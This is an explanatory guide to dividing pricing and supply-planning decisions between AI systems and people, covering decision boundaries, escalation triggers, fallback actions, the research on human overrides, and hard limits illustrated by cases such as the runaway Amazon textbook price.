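# Human-in-the-loop design for AI-assisted pricing and supply decisions: setting decision boundaries and escalation triggers

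## What a mixed decision is and who does what in it

In a mixed decision, an artificial intelligence (AI) system works out the costs and gains of each option, and a person has the final say. Many firms set prices and plan supplies this way. The practice is usually called "human in the loop", but that term can describe a manager who signs off every price or one who glances at a monthly report, so it does not specify who decides.

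Suppose a shop has 300 winter coats priced at €120 and six weeks left in the season. Its software forecasts that 190 coats will sell at 20% off and all 300 at 40% off, and a merchandiser chooses between the two discounts. The 20% discount brings in €18,240 this season, and the 110 leftover coats would net another €5,040 next autumn. The 40% discount brings in €21,600 now and nothing later. It therefore brings in €3,360 more this winter but leaves the shop €1,680 worse off overall.

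Suppose a manufacturer has 600 infusion pumps to ship this month and orders for 1,000: 500 from a distributor, 300 from a hospital group and 200 from small clinics. The distributor's contract carries a penalty of €200 for every late pump. Supplying the distributor first incurs no penalty, giving every customer 60% of its order costs €40,000, and supplying the hospitals and clinics first costs €80,000. Software can calculate these figures in a moment, but a supply manager should decide whether to spend €80,000 so that the hospitals and clinics get their pumps.

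### From forecast to price, and from forecast to order

Algorithmic pricing starts with a forecast of how many units would sell at each price under consideration. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that the forecast at the fashion retailer Zalando covers 15 discount levels for each product in each country. The forecast must estimate how price affects demand, including at prices the shop may never have charged. Past sales are a poor guide to this effect because shops tend to discount products that are already selling badly, so a naive reading of the records makes discounts look useless. Stock then caps the sales forecast, so a shop with 300 coats can sell only 300 even if demand is 400.

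An optimiser, a program that compares the options, then picks the one with the highest score on an objective function, a formula that turns the firm's goals into a single number. Limits narrow its choice. Some express commercial strategy, while others, such as a maximum discount or a maximum weekly change, make the optimiser less likely to set an extreme price because of an unreliable forecast. These limits can be built into the optimiser as constraints. A hard limit is stricter because software outside the AI model blocks any value or action that breaks it, whatever the model proposes.

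Once the resulting price goes live, customers' purchases feed the next forecast, so a manager who changes the price also changes the data behind that forecast. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a paper by Maxime Cohen and co-authors, makes this point about learning systems, where human review affects both today's price and the algorithm's later recommendations.

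Supply planning also begins with a forecast, then takes account of the firm's stock and production capacity. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning*, include forecasting, inventory management, sales operations and replenishment in supply planning. In *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket chains, six AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence) divide the work under human supervision. One forecasts demand, and the others monitor stock, place orders, coordinate with suppliers, plan how to replenish distribution centres and handle exceptions. When stock and capacity cover demand, the firm can set orders almost directly from the forecast. When they fall short, it needs an allocation rule to divide the scarce stock among customers.

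An optimiser can also report a shadow price, which is how much the objective would change if the firm could loosen a constraint by one unit. The objective in this example counts only penalties. If the hospitals and clinics come first, a 601st pump would go to the distributor and save €200 in penalties, so the shadow price of stock is €200. If the distributor comes first, a 601st pump would save no penalty, so the shadow price is zero even though the hospitals and clinics are still 400 pumps short.

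A shop can usually reverse a bad price the next morning, but once a pump has gone to one customer, no other customer can have it. Supply errors can also spread to other firms. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), which tests AI agents in a simulated supply chain, describes how a single local deviation can distort the demand signals that reach firms further up the chain and compound over time.

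### Three arrangements, and what silence means in each

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a mixed decision, the AI system does most of the analysis, and the designer decides how far it also chooses and carries out actions.

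The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's 2003 design standard, includes a ten-step scale. At one step, the system acts once the user approves. At the next, it gives the user a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. Both steps can involve the same recommendation, person and screen, but only the second lets the system act when the user doesn't respond.

Most arrangements in pricing and supply come down to three. Suppose the software proposes 40% off for the coats and the distributor first for the pumps, and the manager is away all month:

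| Arrangement | Coats | Pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend and approve: the AI proposes, a person must say yes | The price stays at €120 | No pump ships; the penalty reaches €100,000 |
| Act unless overridden: the AI acts, a person may step in | The price drops to €72 | The distributor gets 500, everyone else shares 100 |
| Act within limits: the AI acts inside a set range and passes on the rest | A preset action applies, say €90, the lowest price the AI may set alone | A preset action applies, say 60% of each order |

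Recommend and approve may give people less control than it appears to. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied it in nine hotels whose managers received price recommendations from an outside revenue management company. If a manager did nothing, the old price stayed. Managers updated the price for a given room and arrival date about once a month, while the recommendations changed four times as often. When managers did change a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time on average, and 95% of the time when the proposed change exceeded 10% of the current price. Ideally, the largest changes would get the closest scrutiny, but accepting took a single click, while setting a different price meant opening other screens and typing it in.

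Garcia and colleagues estimate that this arrangement reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1 to 2 percent, compared with never changing prices. Letting the algorithm set prices would have reduced it by 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel, mostly because prices would have changed more often. These estimates come from a model fitted to the hotels' data; nobody tested delegation in practice. But the researchers did observe that, although managers had the formal right to decide, the old price stayed in place on most days because nobody changed it.

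"Act unless overridden" suits decisions too numerous for a team to approve one by one. A person overrides the AI by replacing its recommendation or action with another. At Zalando, where algorithms set prices by default, overrides made up about 7% of daily prices in the period that Huelden and colleagues studied. The danger is that a bad decision can take effect during weeks when nobody is checking. Michael Ross, of the retail analytics company EDITED, describes in VentureBeat a fashion retailer whose swimwear season started slowly because of cold weather. Its new markdown system responded by discounting the whole range until it sold out, which left the retailer with no swimwear and lost it millions in margin. Ross works for a vendor and does not name the retailer, so the story shows how this kind of failure can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

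An AI that acts within limits needs a decision boundary, which the firm sets in advance to separate what the AI may do alone from what needs a person. Garcia and colleagues note that some pricing companies already sell software that makes changes within a target price range and requires approval outside it. An escalation trigger is the measurable condition that passes a case to a named person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists low confidence, irreversible actions and spending above a set amount as typical triggers. In a supply example from *Think Before You Act* (2026), an inventory agent may normally switch to a verified alternative supplier by itself, but once a disruption alert is active, the same switch goes to the supply chain manager, along with the context and the agent's reasoning.

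If the manager does not answer in time, the system takes its fallback action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests that systems deny an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. That default is safe only when doing nothing does little harm, so it is sensible for a payment or a deletion. For the pumps it is the worst choice, because shipping nothing costs €100,000 in penalties and leaves the hospitals without pumps.

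### Why firms keep a person at all

Delegation might have served those hotels better, but one reason to keep a manager is private information, meaning something relevant that the person knows and the AI's data do not contain. Hosseini Dolatabad argues in *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* that a manager may notice political tension in a supplier's region, or trouble with local labour, long before either appears in a dataset. This advantage can shrink, because once a forecasting system includes the weather, the merchandiser who knew about the cold weeks no longer knows anything extra. Managers may also fail to use the information they have. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the hotel managers had access to potentially very precise information about the right price but rarely used it.

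Responsibility is another reason. Air Canada argued in 2024 that a chatbot which had given a passenger wrong fare information was "responsible for its own actions", and lost. Ariño (2025), in *How I use artificial intelligence to make better decisions in business*, concludes from the case that a firm remains liable for decisions it delegates to AI. That is a good reason to name someone who answers for the outcome, but a weaker reason to have that person approve every price. The firm is liable either way, and a manager who approves prices without reading them puts a name on the record without checking anything.

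The reason least likely to fade as the software improves is that some choices are between values, and no forecast settles them. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, give a clean example from Zalando's sales campaigns. For each article their optimiser picks the discount *d* that maximises

LTP(*d*) + α × NMV(*d*)

where LTP is long-term profit, NMV is net merchandise value (roughly, revenue after returns and sales tax), and α is the weight on revenue now. Take the coats, and leave returns and taxes aside. The deeper discount adds €3,360 of revenue this season and costs €1,680 of long-term profit, so it wins whenever α is above 0.5. A merchandiser who sets α at 0.6 is willing to give up 60 cents of later profit for a euro of revenue today. The software can estimate both amounts, but sales data contain no right value of α. Each value leads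 to a choice that no alternative beats on both counts at once (economists call such a choice Pareto-efficient). The system therefore computes offers for several values and leaves the selection to people.

In this design, the person who chooses α settles the trade-off for a whole assortment without looking at any prices, so a person can have the final say over a decision without approving each case.

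Hosseini Dolatabad describes the same gap in supply decisions. Fast-fashion firms that react quickly to demand may have fewer unsold garments in the shops but more wasted fabric and half-finished stock earlier in the chain. An optimiser whose objective counts only unsold garments will score that as an improvement, so a person has to decide that the wasted fabric matters too.

### Following too much and following too little

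People who work with such systems sometimes follow them when they are wrong, which is called automation bias, or reject them when they are right, which is called algorithm aversion. The FAA chapter divides the errors of automation bias into omission, where the user fails to notice that something has gone wrong, and commission, where the user accepts the system's decision without cross-checking it or despite contrary information. A merchandiser who never opens the swimwear report commits an error of omission, while one who approves the markdown despite having the weather record commits an error of commission. Hosseini Dolatabad suggests that employees may follow a recommendation even without trusting it, because challenging it feels professionally risky.

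In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied algorithm aversion in a laboratory experiment with 300 participants who set prices in two-firm markets. Participants in one group could hand their pricing to an algorithm, but could not take it back until the next game. Those in a second group could take the algorithm's recommendations and override them in any round. A third group had no algorithm. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across games and was significantly higher where people could override, though it fell in both groups as they gained experience. Refusing the algorithm was not always a mistake, since a participant could sometimes profit by undercutting a rival's algorithm.

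This makes adherence, the share of recommendations that people follow, hard to interpret. Buyers at a car-parts retailer rejected more than half of an algorithm's proposals to drop slow-selling products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The retailer could not tell whether they acted out of pride or because they had information the system lacked, and two researchers, Kushwaha and Kesavan, designed an experiment to find out. The hotel managers' 84% is just as ambiguous. Nobody can say whether a rate is too high or too low without knowing how often the recommendations were right.

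### The design task

A firm that sets up a mixed decision has five questions to answer, preferably before the software goes live.

1. What should people keep? The weight on revenue today and the priority of hospitals over a distributor are candidates; the price of one coat on one Tuesday probably is not.
2. What should the firm limit? The AI system needs a range in which it may act alone, and hard limits for whatever it must never do.
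3. What should the system escalate? Here the firm trades review cost, what it costs to have a person look at a case, against error cost, what a wrong action costs. A trigger that relies on the system's own confidence also depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Of the forecasts that it gives a 90% chance, about nine in ten should come true.
4. How should the person review a case and answer it? The hotels' single click shows how much the effort of disagreeing can matter, and somebody must choose the fallback action for the days when no answer comes.
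5. How will the firm check that any of this works? IMDA recommends tracking how often people override and how quickly they respond, since a very low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It may equally be a sign of a good algorithm, and the firm needs outcome data to tell which.

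## Choosing which decisions people should keep

People should keep a decision when what they know is worth more than the harm they do by changing good recommendations, plus the cost of their time. In short, human discretion pays when

value of private information > loss from bias and noise + review cost

Bias is consistent error in one direction, such as overestimating sales, and noise is random error. The test applies to a group of similar decisions because nobody can know in advance whether a particular override will turn out well.

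Suppose a buyer at a parts retailer reviews 1,000 stocking recommendations at a cost of €4 each. She improves 60 of them by €150 each and makes 90 worse by €50 each. Her improvements gain the firm €9,000, her mistakes lose it €4,500 and the review costs €4,000, so the firm gains €500 overall. Now suppose that 100 of the recommendations are for new products, and that these include 40 of her improvements but only 10 of her mistakes. The firm then gains €5,100 from her reviews of new products and loses €4,600 on the other 900. It should have her review only the new products, even though the net effect of all her reviews is small.

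### Why knowing something is not enough

A person can have real private information and still make forecasts worse. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, work out when this happens. Call the algorithm's forecast error ε, which is positive when the forecast is too high, and call the person's adjustment η. The error after the adjustment is ε + η. Its variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter, is

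Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

The first term is the scatter in the algorithm's errors, and the second is the scatter the person adds. The third, the covariance, is negative if the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Ignoring bias, the adjustments help only when the covariance is below −½ Var(η).

Suppose the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units and the person's adjustments have a standard deviation of 6. The variances are 100 and 36, so adjustments made at random raise the variance of the final error from 100 to 136. If the adjustments have a correlation of −0.2 with the algorithm's errors, the person knows something, but the variance is still 112. It returns to 100 at a correlation of −0.3 and falls to 76 at −0.5.

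The merchants in this study, who worked for a US chain of car-parts shops, met this condition comfortably. Their adjustments added 2,361 to the variance, so they needed a covariance below −1,181 to reduce it overall. Their covariance was −2,065, which gave a net reduction of 1,768.

### Overruling the tool, or correcting its forecast

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) describe an earlier trial at a car-parts retailer whose buyers kept rejecting an algorithm's proposals to drop products. The trial tested whether the buyers had useful information that the algorithm lacked. For each product, the retailer carried out the algorithm's proposal in a randomly chosen 15% of the affected stores and followed the buyers' decisions in the rest. After 12 months, the buyers' overrides had reduced profitability by 5.77%. The retailer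 estimated that holding stock cost 25% of the product's cost, so keeping a slow-selling part was expensive even if it eventually sold.

The same buyers beat the algorithm on growth-stage products, those new to the market. George Mason University reports that the buyers' decisions were more than 23% more profitable on these products. But most of the parts were mature or in decline, and the algorithm did better on those, so the overall result was a loss.

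The buyers' advantage over the algorithm came from their conversations with suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealership, which gets its parts from the original manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns which parts are selling before an independent retailer has any sales to analyse. The researchers' interviews showed that buyers and suppliers talked about this all the time. The algorithm had data on car registrations, weather and product histories, but not what buyers learned from these conversations.

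The 2025 experiment, which covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products, let merchants intervene earlier in the process. For one group of products, merchants could change the demand forecast before an inventory algorithm used it. For the other group, the algorithm used the unchanged forecast. Kesavan and colleagues found that letting merchants adjust the forecast raised profit by 4.92% on average.

People again did particularly well on new products. Merchants' adjustments cut the mean squared error of those forecasts from 5.98 to 2.35 on the researchers' scale. For established products, the error barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25, but merchants still raised profits on those with high margins. This is possible because mean squared error gives every product the same weight, while a shop earns far more by correcting the forecast for a very profitable part than for one that makes little money.

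The gains were also concentrated in the products with the highest gross margins. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by the previous year's gross margin (units sold times margin per unit) and divided them into ten equal groups. The top two groups accounted for 97% of the net profit gain from human adjustments. The top three accounted for 107%, because adjustments reduced profits in three of the lower groups. These figures suggest the retailer would have earned slightly more if merchants had reviewed only those three groups, or 30% of the products. This needs testing in a new trial, because the researchers identified the best groups after seeing the results. But merchants weren't concentrating on the products where they could help. They changed the forecast for 82% of high-margin established products and 79% of low-margin ones.

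There is a good argument for letting people correct forecasts but not change final decisions. If a merchant hears that a new part often fails, she knows something about demand, but probably not which of several hundred stores should stock it. If she raises the forecast, the algorithm can still weigh the extra sales in each store against the cost of holding stock. If she instead blocks the part's removal from a store, she makes that calculation herself, perhaps without noticing.

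The two experiments cannot prove the argument, though, because they differ in other ways. In the first, buyers reviewed only products that the algorithm had marked for removal, and they could override it only to keep a part on the shelf. The second covered a much broader range of products, and merchants could move a forecast up or down. Nobody randomly assigned merchants to correct forecasts or override final decisions on the same products, so the difference between 4.92% and −5.77% does not measure the value of moving the point of intervention.

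Laboratory experiments give the argument some further support. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers in *Management Science*, describes a method by Flicker that takes a manager's forecast, removes its usual biases and calculates the order from it. In eight experiments, this method beat both the managers' own orders and the comparison algorithms. Because it corrects bias as well as changing what people are asked to provide, these experiments also cannot show how much of the improvement came from either change alone. They do suggest that a firm should ask people what they know before asking them for an order quantity.

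### New products do not always favour people

Both car-parts experiments suggest giving people more say over new products. An experiment in China found nearly the opposite. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied a large consumer-goods supplier that forecast demand from one of China's biggest online retailers. They randomly assigned each of 1,888 products to one of three levels of human involvement for 50 weeks.

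The forecasting process had six steps. At the lowest level of human involvement, people took no part. At the middle level, they could intervene in two steps: estimating the retailer's share of demand in each region and deciding how to weigh the supplier's forecast against the retailer's. At the highest level, they could intervene in all six. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience in online retail.

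The researchers counted products as new for six months after launch. These are the average errors as a percentage of actual demand, so lower is better:

| Forecast | No people | People in two steps | People in all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
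| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |

Full human involvement more than doubled the forecast error for new products at both horizons but halved the error for established products 13 weeks ahead. Involvement in two steps did not clearly harm forecasts for new products and gave the best short-term forecasts for established ones.

These figures deserve some caution. The researchers analysed only the final week, in April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted shopping in China. Only 269 products had full human involvement, and about a quarter of all products were new, so the worst results probably come from around 70 products. The study also measured accuracy rather than profit, and the car-parts experiment shows that the two can be quite different.

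Still, the conflict casts doubt on the simple rule that new products should go to people. The car-parts buyers had information that the algorithm lacked. In China, the algorithm already received the retailer's demand signals and promotion schedule, so the forecasters may have had less to add. New products are hard for both people and algorithms to forecast, so people should handle them only when someone has useful information that the algorithm lacks.

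### What else an override contains

An override can also reflect pressure from someone who wants a different result. Jen Choi and three other accounting researchers studied stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer and described their work in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. CIMA, a professional body for management accountants, funded the study. The retailer supplied nearly half a million parts, but an average store had room for about 25,000. A model chose which parts to stock, and a handful of managers could override it.

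In the product category studied, managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations. Roughly four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. In another 10% of decisions, managers left a recommendation alone when they might have improved it.

Managers did add value when the model had little historical data or when demand was volatile, and they overrode somewhat more often in those cases. The researchers take this as evidence that managers know when to step in, but managers did not reserve their overrides for the cases where they did better. The odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers overrode 48% of recommendations for the older parts, that would mean about 50% for the new ones.

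Some of the stores belonged to independent owners, who worried about tying up cash and saw the model as a way to sell them more stock. Managers overrode recommendations about as often for these stores as for company stores, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores reduced the stock, compared with 7% for company stores. These reductions often left out parts that would probably have sold. The managers may have made them deliberately to keep the owners happy. By the test at the start of this section, that counts as bias, because it moves the decision away from what the firm wants.

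Planners can also count the same information twice. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) analysed 30 million forecasts from a large European retailer in 2019, one for each product, store and day. On average, planners' adjustments did not make the forecasts more accurate. Large increases were common and often wrong, while large reductions were rarer and generally more accurate.

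According to the research team's press release on the science news service idw, only half of the interventions improved the forecast. Planners tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the AI had already taken into account. Suppose a shop normally sells 500 ice creams on a Saturday, and the AI forecasts 600 because of a predicted heatwave. A planner who sees the weather report and adds another 100 counts the heatwave twice. She can avoid this mistake only if she knows which data the forecast uses.

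A grocer might respond by letting planners reduce forecasts freely but asking for a reason when they raise them. That would be sensible at this retailer, but it would not work everywhere, because at the independent car-parts stores the reductions were the suspicious changes.

People may also adjust forecasts differently when the firm replaces its software, even if they know no more than before. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system. In the field data, people made significantly larger adjustments to the AI's forecasts. In both the laboratory and the field, they reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecast came from AI. They also adjusted less as the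 algorithm improved.

The field comparison is a before-and-after study, so other things may have changed at the retailer during the move. But the laboratory experiments also found the stronger reaction to poor AI performance, so the move alone is unlikely to explain it. McKinley and colleagues attribute the reaction to disappointment, since people expect more of AI and so judge its mistakes more harshly. A firm that measured the value of its planners' overrides under the old system should therefore measure it again under the new one, because the overrides may do more damage even if the planners know as much as they did before.

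John Aloysius, one of the researchers, advises planners to intervene only when they know about a special event that isn't in the system's data, such as a supplier strike, a weather event or a competitor's supply problems. This is good advice as long as the planner checks that the data doesn't already cover the event. At the European grocer, it would often have covered the weather.

### People and AI together, across many tasks

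In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations tended to fall short of that standard when the task was to make a decision, and to exceed it when people alone were better than the AI.

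This is a demanding comparison, since a firm may not know beforehand whether its buyer or its algorithm is better. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's AI systems, so the average is little evidence of how any particular tool performs now. The pattern is still useful. Adding a person to a system that usually outperforms them is likely to make the results worse, unless the person can tell which cases are the exceptions.

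Later work helps explain why people find this so hard. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people tend to average their own forecast and the algorithm's in fixed proportions. Suppose the algorithm forecasts 100 sales, a planner expects 140, and she always settles halfway, at 120. That may be too low if she knows a competitor has run out of stock, and it is probably too high if she only has a hunch. She follows the algorithm too much when she has relevant information and too little when she doesn't. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem.

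People and algorithms can also do better together than either does alone. In Wang and colleagues' field experiment on loan applications, the combination beat both the evaluators and the algorithm in all four settings tested. The gains were largest when evaluators noticed contradictions in the algorithm's output and overrode it for that reason.

### Sorting six decisions

A firm can sort its decisions by how often they come up, whether it can reverse them, how much a mistake could cost, whether anyone has private information, whether people disagree about what the firm should value, and whether a law or contract restricts the choice or requires a person to make it.

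The table applies them to six decisions in pricing and supply. The entries are judgements about typical firms, and a particular firm may need to change them.

| Decision | Frequency | Reversible? | Size of loss | Private information | Contested values | Legal duty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This week's price for an established coat | Thousands a week | Next day | Small | Rare | No | Unlikely | AI alone |
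| The weight on revenue today against later profit | Once per campaign | At the next campaign | Large | Some | Yes | Unlikely | Person |
| The price of generators during a storm | A few times a year | The price is; lost goodwill may not be | Large | Some | Yes | Likely | Person |
| A shop's daily milk order | Every day in every shop | Next day, apart from waste | Small | Rare | No | Unlikely | AI alone, with people reporting special events |
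| The first order for a new car part | Hundreds a year | Slowly | Medium | Often | No | Unlikely | Person can correct the forecast; AI calculates the order |
| Who gets scarce infusion pumps | Rare | No | Large | Often | Yes | Likely | Person chooses the allocation rule; AI applies it |

The firm should first check whether the law requires a person to decide and whether the decision involves contested values, such as choosing between avoiding penalties and supplying hospitals. The test for private information cannot settle either question. If either applies, the firm needs a person to decide, even if the algorithm is better.

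Software can still help that person a lot by showing them several good options. San Francisco's school district had to redesign its start times while balancing transport costs, policy rules and the wishes of the people affected. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Lian and colleagues built a tool that let policymakers explore thousands of near-optimal timetables instead of accepting a single answer. The new timetable saves $5 million a year. The manager with 600 pumps could likewise compare several allocation rules, along with the penalties and the number of pumps each customer would receive under each rule.

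The test matters most for the coat, the milk and the car part, where everyone broadly agrees on the goal. A new car part is worth a buyer's time because suppliers may have told her how it is selling elsewhere. Reviewing an established coat usually isn't worth a merchandiser's time, though there is less evidence on pricing than on stock decisions. Huelden and colleagues used two field experiments at Zalando to measure the value of managers' price overrides.

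Frequency matters because the total cost of review grows with the number of decisions. Suppose a grocer has 200 shops, each ordering 50 chilled products a day. If reviewing an order takes €1 of a planner's time, reviewing them all costs €10,000 a day, and there is little to gain from reviewing milk orders. But a planner may know something the system doesn't, such as that 30,000 people are coming to one town for a football match. She can enter that once, and the system can use it in every order for the shops nearby without her reviewing them.

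Reversibility affects how soon a person has to act. The firm can let the AI set coat prices and have a merchandiser correct them later, but any review of the pump shipment has to happen before it leaves. If decisions are both frequent and irreversible, a person should choose the rule in advance, because there will be no time to consider each one before it takes effect.

A large possible loss does not by itself mean that a person should decide. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca), a study of clearance pricing at Zara, describes pricing software that listed a textbook at $23 million and another failure that priced thousands of products at £0.01. The penny prices cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Recognizing these errors required no private information, and a person checking thousands of prices could easily have missed them. A hard limit on prices would have blocked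 them at almost no cost.

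## Setting the limits within which the AI may act

A firm can set hard limits on how high or low a price or order may go, how fast it may change, how much the AI may commit in total, which products, suppliers or customers the AI may deal with, and how long its permission lasts. These limits cost almost nothing to run, but somebody has to choose their values, and a badly chosen limit can lose more money than the errors it prevents would have.

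### Clipping a value to a range

For a single number, the usual limit is a floor and a ceiling. When the AI proposes a value outside them, software replaces it with the nearer of the two. Engineers call this clipping:

final value = min(max(AI value, floor), ceiling)

In an example from Rotman Insights Hub's *'Don't fire the humans.' Why people are still needed through AI's boom*, a person expects today's price to be 3% to 7% higher than yesterday's, but the AI proposes a rise of 10%. Because 10% is above the person's range, the system raises the price by 7%, the range's upper limit.

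This example is based on *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022), which works out mathematically when clipping beats the AI's own value. Chen, Hu and Li assume that profit rises up to a best price and falls beyond it. Clipping then never does harm as long as the range contains the best price. If the best rise is 6%, for instance, 7% lies between it and the AI's proposal, so 7% must be an improvement. But if the best rise is 9%, which is outside the range, clipping moves the price from one point off to two.

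A range that is sometimes wrong can still help on average, provided its mistakes do less harm than the AI mistakes it corrects. That condition becomes harder to meet as the AI gathers data. Suppose daily sales vary with a standard deviation of 100 units and the AI forecasts by averaging past days. With 50 days of data, a ceiling is sure to help if, when it is too low, the gap is typically no more than 10 units. With 5,000 days, that margin shrinks to 1 unit. Few people know demand that precisely, so their limits usually add nothing to an algorithm that has plenty of good data and a suitable model.

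Chen and colleagues identify three circumstances in which clipping can help however much data the AI has. One is when the AI doesn't account for a competitor's prices. Suppose a shop sells 100 − 10*p* + 4*r* sandwiches a day when it charges €*p* and the shop next door charges €*r*. If the two prices have always been the same, an algorithm that uses only the shop's own records will estimate demand as 100 − 6*p* and charge €8.33. When the neighbour charges €6.25, that price brings in €347 a day, while matching the neighbour brings in €391. Matching brings in more than the algorithm's price whenever the neighbour charges between €2.78 and €8.33.

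Clipping can also help when the AI assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand. A manager can find the most profitable price the firm has tried and set the floor and ceiling at the nearest tried prices below and above it. This catches only large errors. In the paper's example, the best price is 4, the manager's range is 4 to 6, and the algorithm sets a price of about 5.05 because its demand model is wrong. Clipping doesn't change that price because it is within the range, although it earns about 5% less than the best price.

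The remaining case is faulty data. Suppose true demand never exceeds 500 units, but one sales record in ten is 200 units too high, which makes every forecast 20 units too high. A ceiling between 480 and 520 improves some forecasts and makes none worse. A ceiling below 480 makes some forecasts worse, and one above 520 never applies.

These results are proofs about simple models, and the researchers did not test clipping in any firm. The proofs support using limits where the AI has a known weakness, but not Rotman Insights Hub's broader claim that combining people and AI gives the best business outcomes.

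### The $23 million textbook and the £0.01 listings

Two Amazon sellers used software with no price ceiling to set their prices for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, based on each other's. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the first seller charged 99.83% of the second's price and the second charged 127% of the first's, so each daily round of changes raised both prices by about 27%. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) reports that when a biologist first came across the book, the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011. AskWoody reports that the first seller cut its price to $106.23 the next day and the second followed with $134.97.

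A ceiling of $200 on either seller's price would have stopped both from climbing further, because each followed the other. At 27% a day, a price that starts at $134.97 passes $200 on the second day and reaches $23.7 million after about 51 days. A limit on the rate of change would only have delayed the rise. If the second seller had capped its increases at 10% a day, the book would still have reached $23.7 million, but after 127 days.

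On 12 December 2014, RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts sellers' prices to keep them competitive, cut prices on Amazon's UK site to as little as £0.01. *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (Smith, 2014) describes a self-reinforcing loop that kept lowering the prices. A price floor equal to what each seller had paid for the goods would have stopped the fall at that level. The sandwich shop needs a floor too, because the neighbour whose price it matches may be making a mistake.

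The fault lasted from 7pm to 8pm, but ChannelX reports that some sellers made many hundreds of sales in that hour. A video games retailer told Channel 4 News that it had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78 (*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014). Amazon said it had cancelled the "vast majority" of the purchases (Engadget, *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny*, 2014), so the final losses are unclear. Smith puts them at up to $30,000 for some businesses, well below the £100,000 that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite.

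Even without a price floor, a limit on total exposure would have contained the damage. For example, software could have stopped a seller's listings once the seller had lost £500 on sales below cost. This check would have needed only the price and cost of each order, and it would have worked on a Friday evening when nobody was watching.

### Choosing the value of each limit

The examples in this table are for the coat shop and for a firm that orders stock.

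| Limit | Example | Data needed | Cost if too tight | Cost if too loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | A coat costs between €46 and €120 | Unit cost, value of leftover stock, past prices | The firm misses good prices in unusual weeks | Bad prices lose money on every sale |
| Rate of change | A price moves at most 5% a day | Size of past changes, time taken to notice an error | Prices lag behind real changes in demand or cost | A price can go badly wrong before anyone notices |
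| Total exposure | Orders total at most €50,000 a week | Forecast demand, available cash, orders already placed | The firm runs short when demand really rises | A burst of orders fills the warehouse |
| Scope | The AI prices only established coats and orders only from approved suppliers | Sales history, supplier checks, contracts | People spend time on routine cases | The AI acts where it lacks data |
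| Time of validity | A ceiling lapses after a week | How quickly the facts behind the limit change | People keep having to renew it | An outdated limit blocks good prices or allows bad ones |

The €46 floor is roughly what each leftover coat would net next autumn. If the shop cares only about total profit, it should keep a coat rather than sell it now for less than that.

When limiting the rate of change, the firm should first consider how long it takes to notice an error. If a shop reviews its sales once a week, a faulty system could cut a price by 30% before the next review under a limit of 5% a day, compared with 13% under a limit of 2% a day.

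The firm can then replay old proposals to see how much money each limit would have saved or lost. Suppose a weekly limit of 10% would have blocked 300 good price changes worth €20 each and five bad ones that lost €2,000 each, for a net saving of €4,000. A limit of 20% would have blocked only 40 of the good changes and four of the bad ones, saving €7,200. The looser limit is better even though it lets through one additional bad change. But a year of records may contain nothing as bad as the penny listings, so the firm should also test each limit on invented failures, such as a misplaced decimal point.

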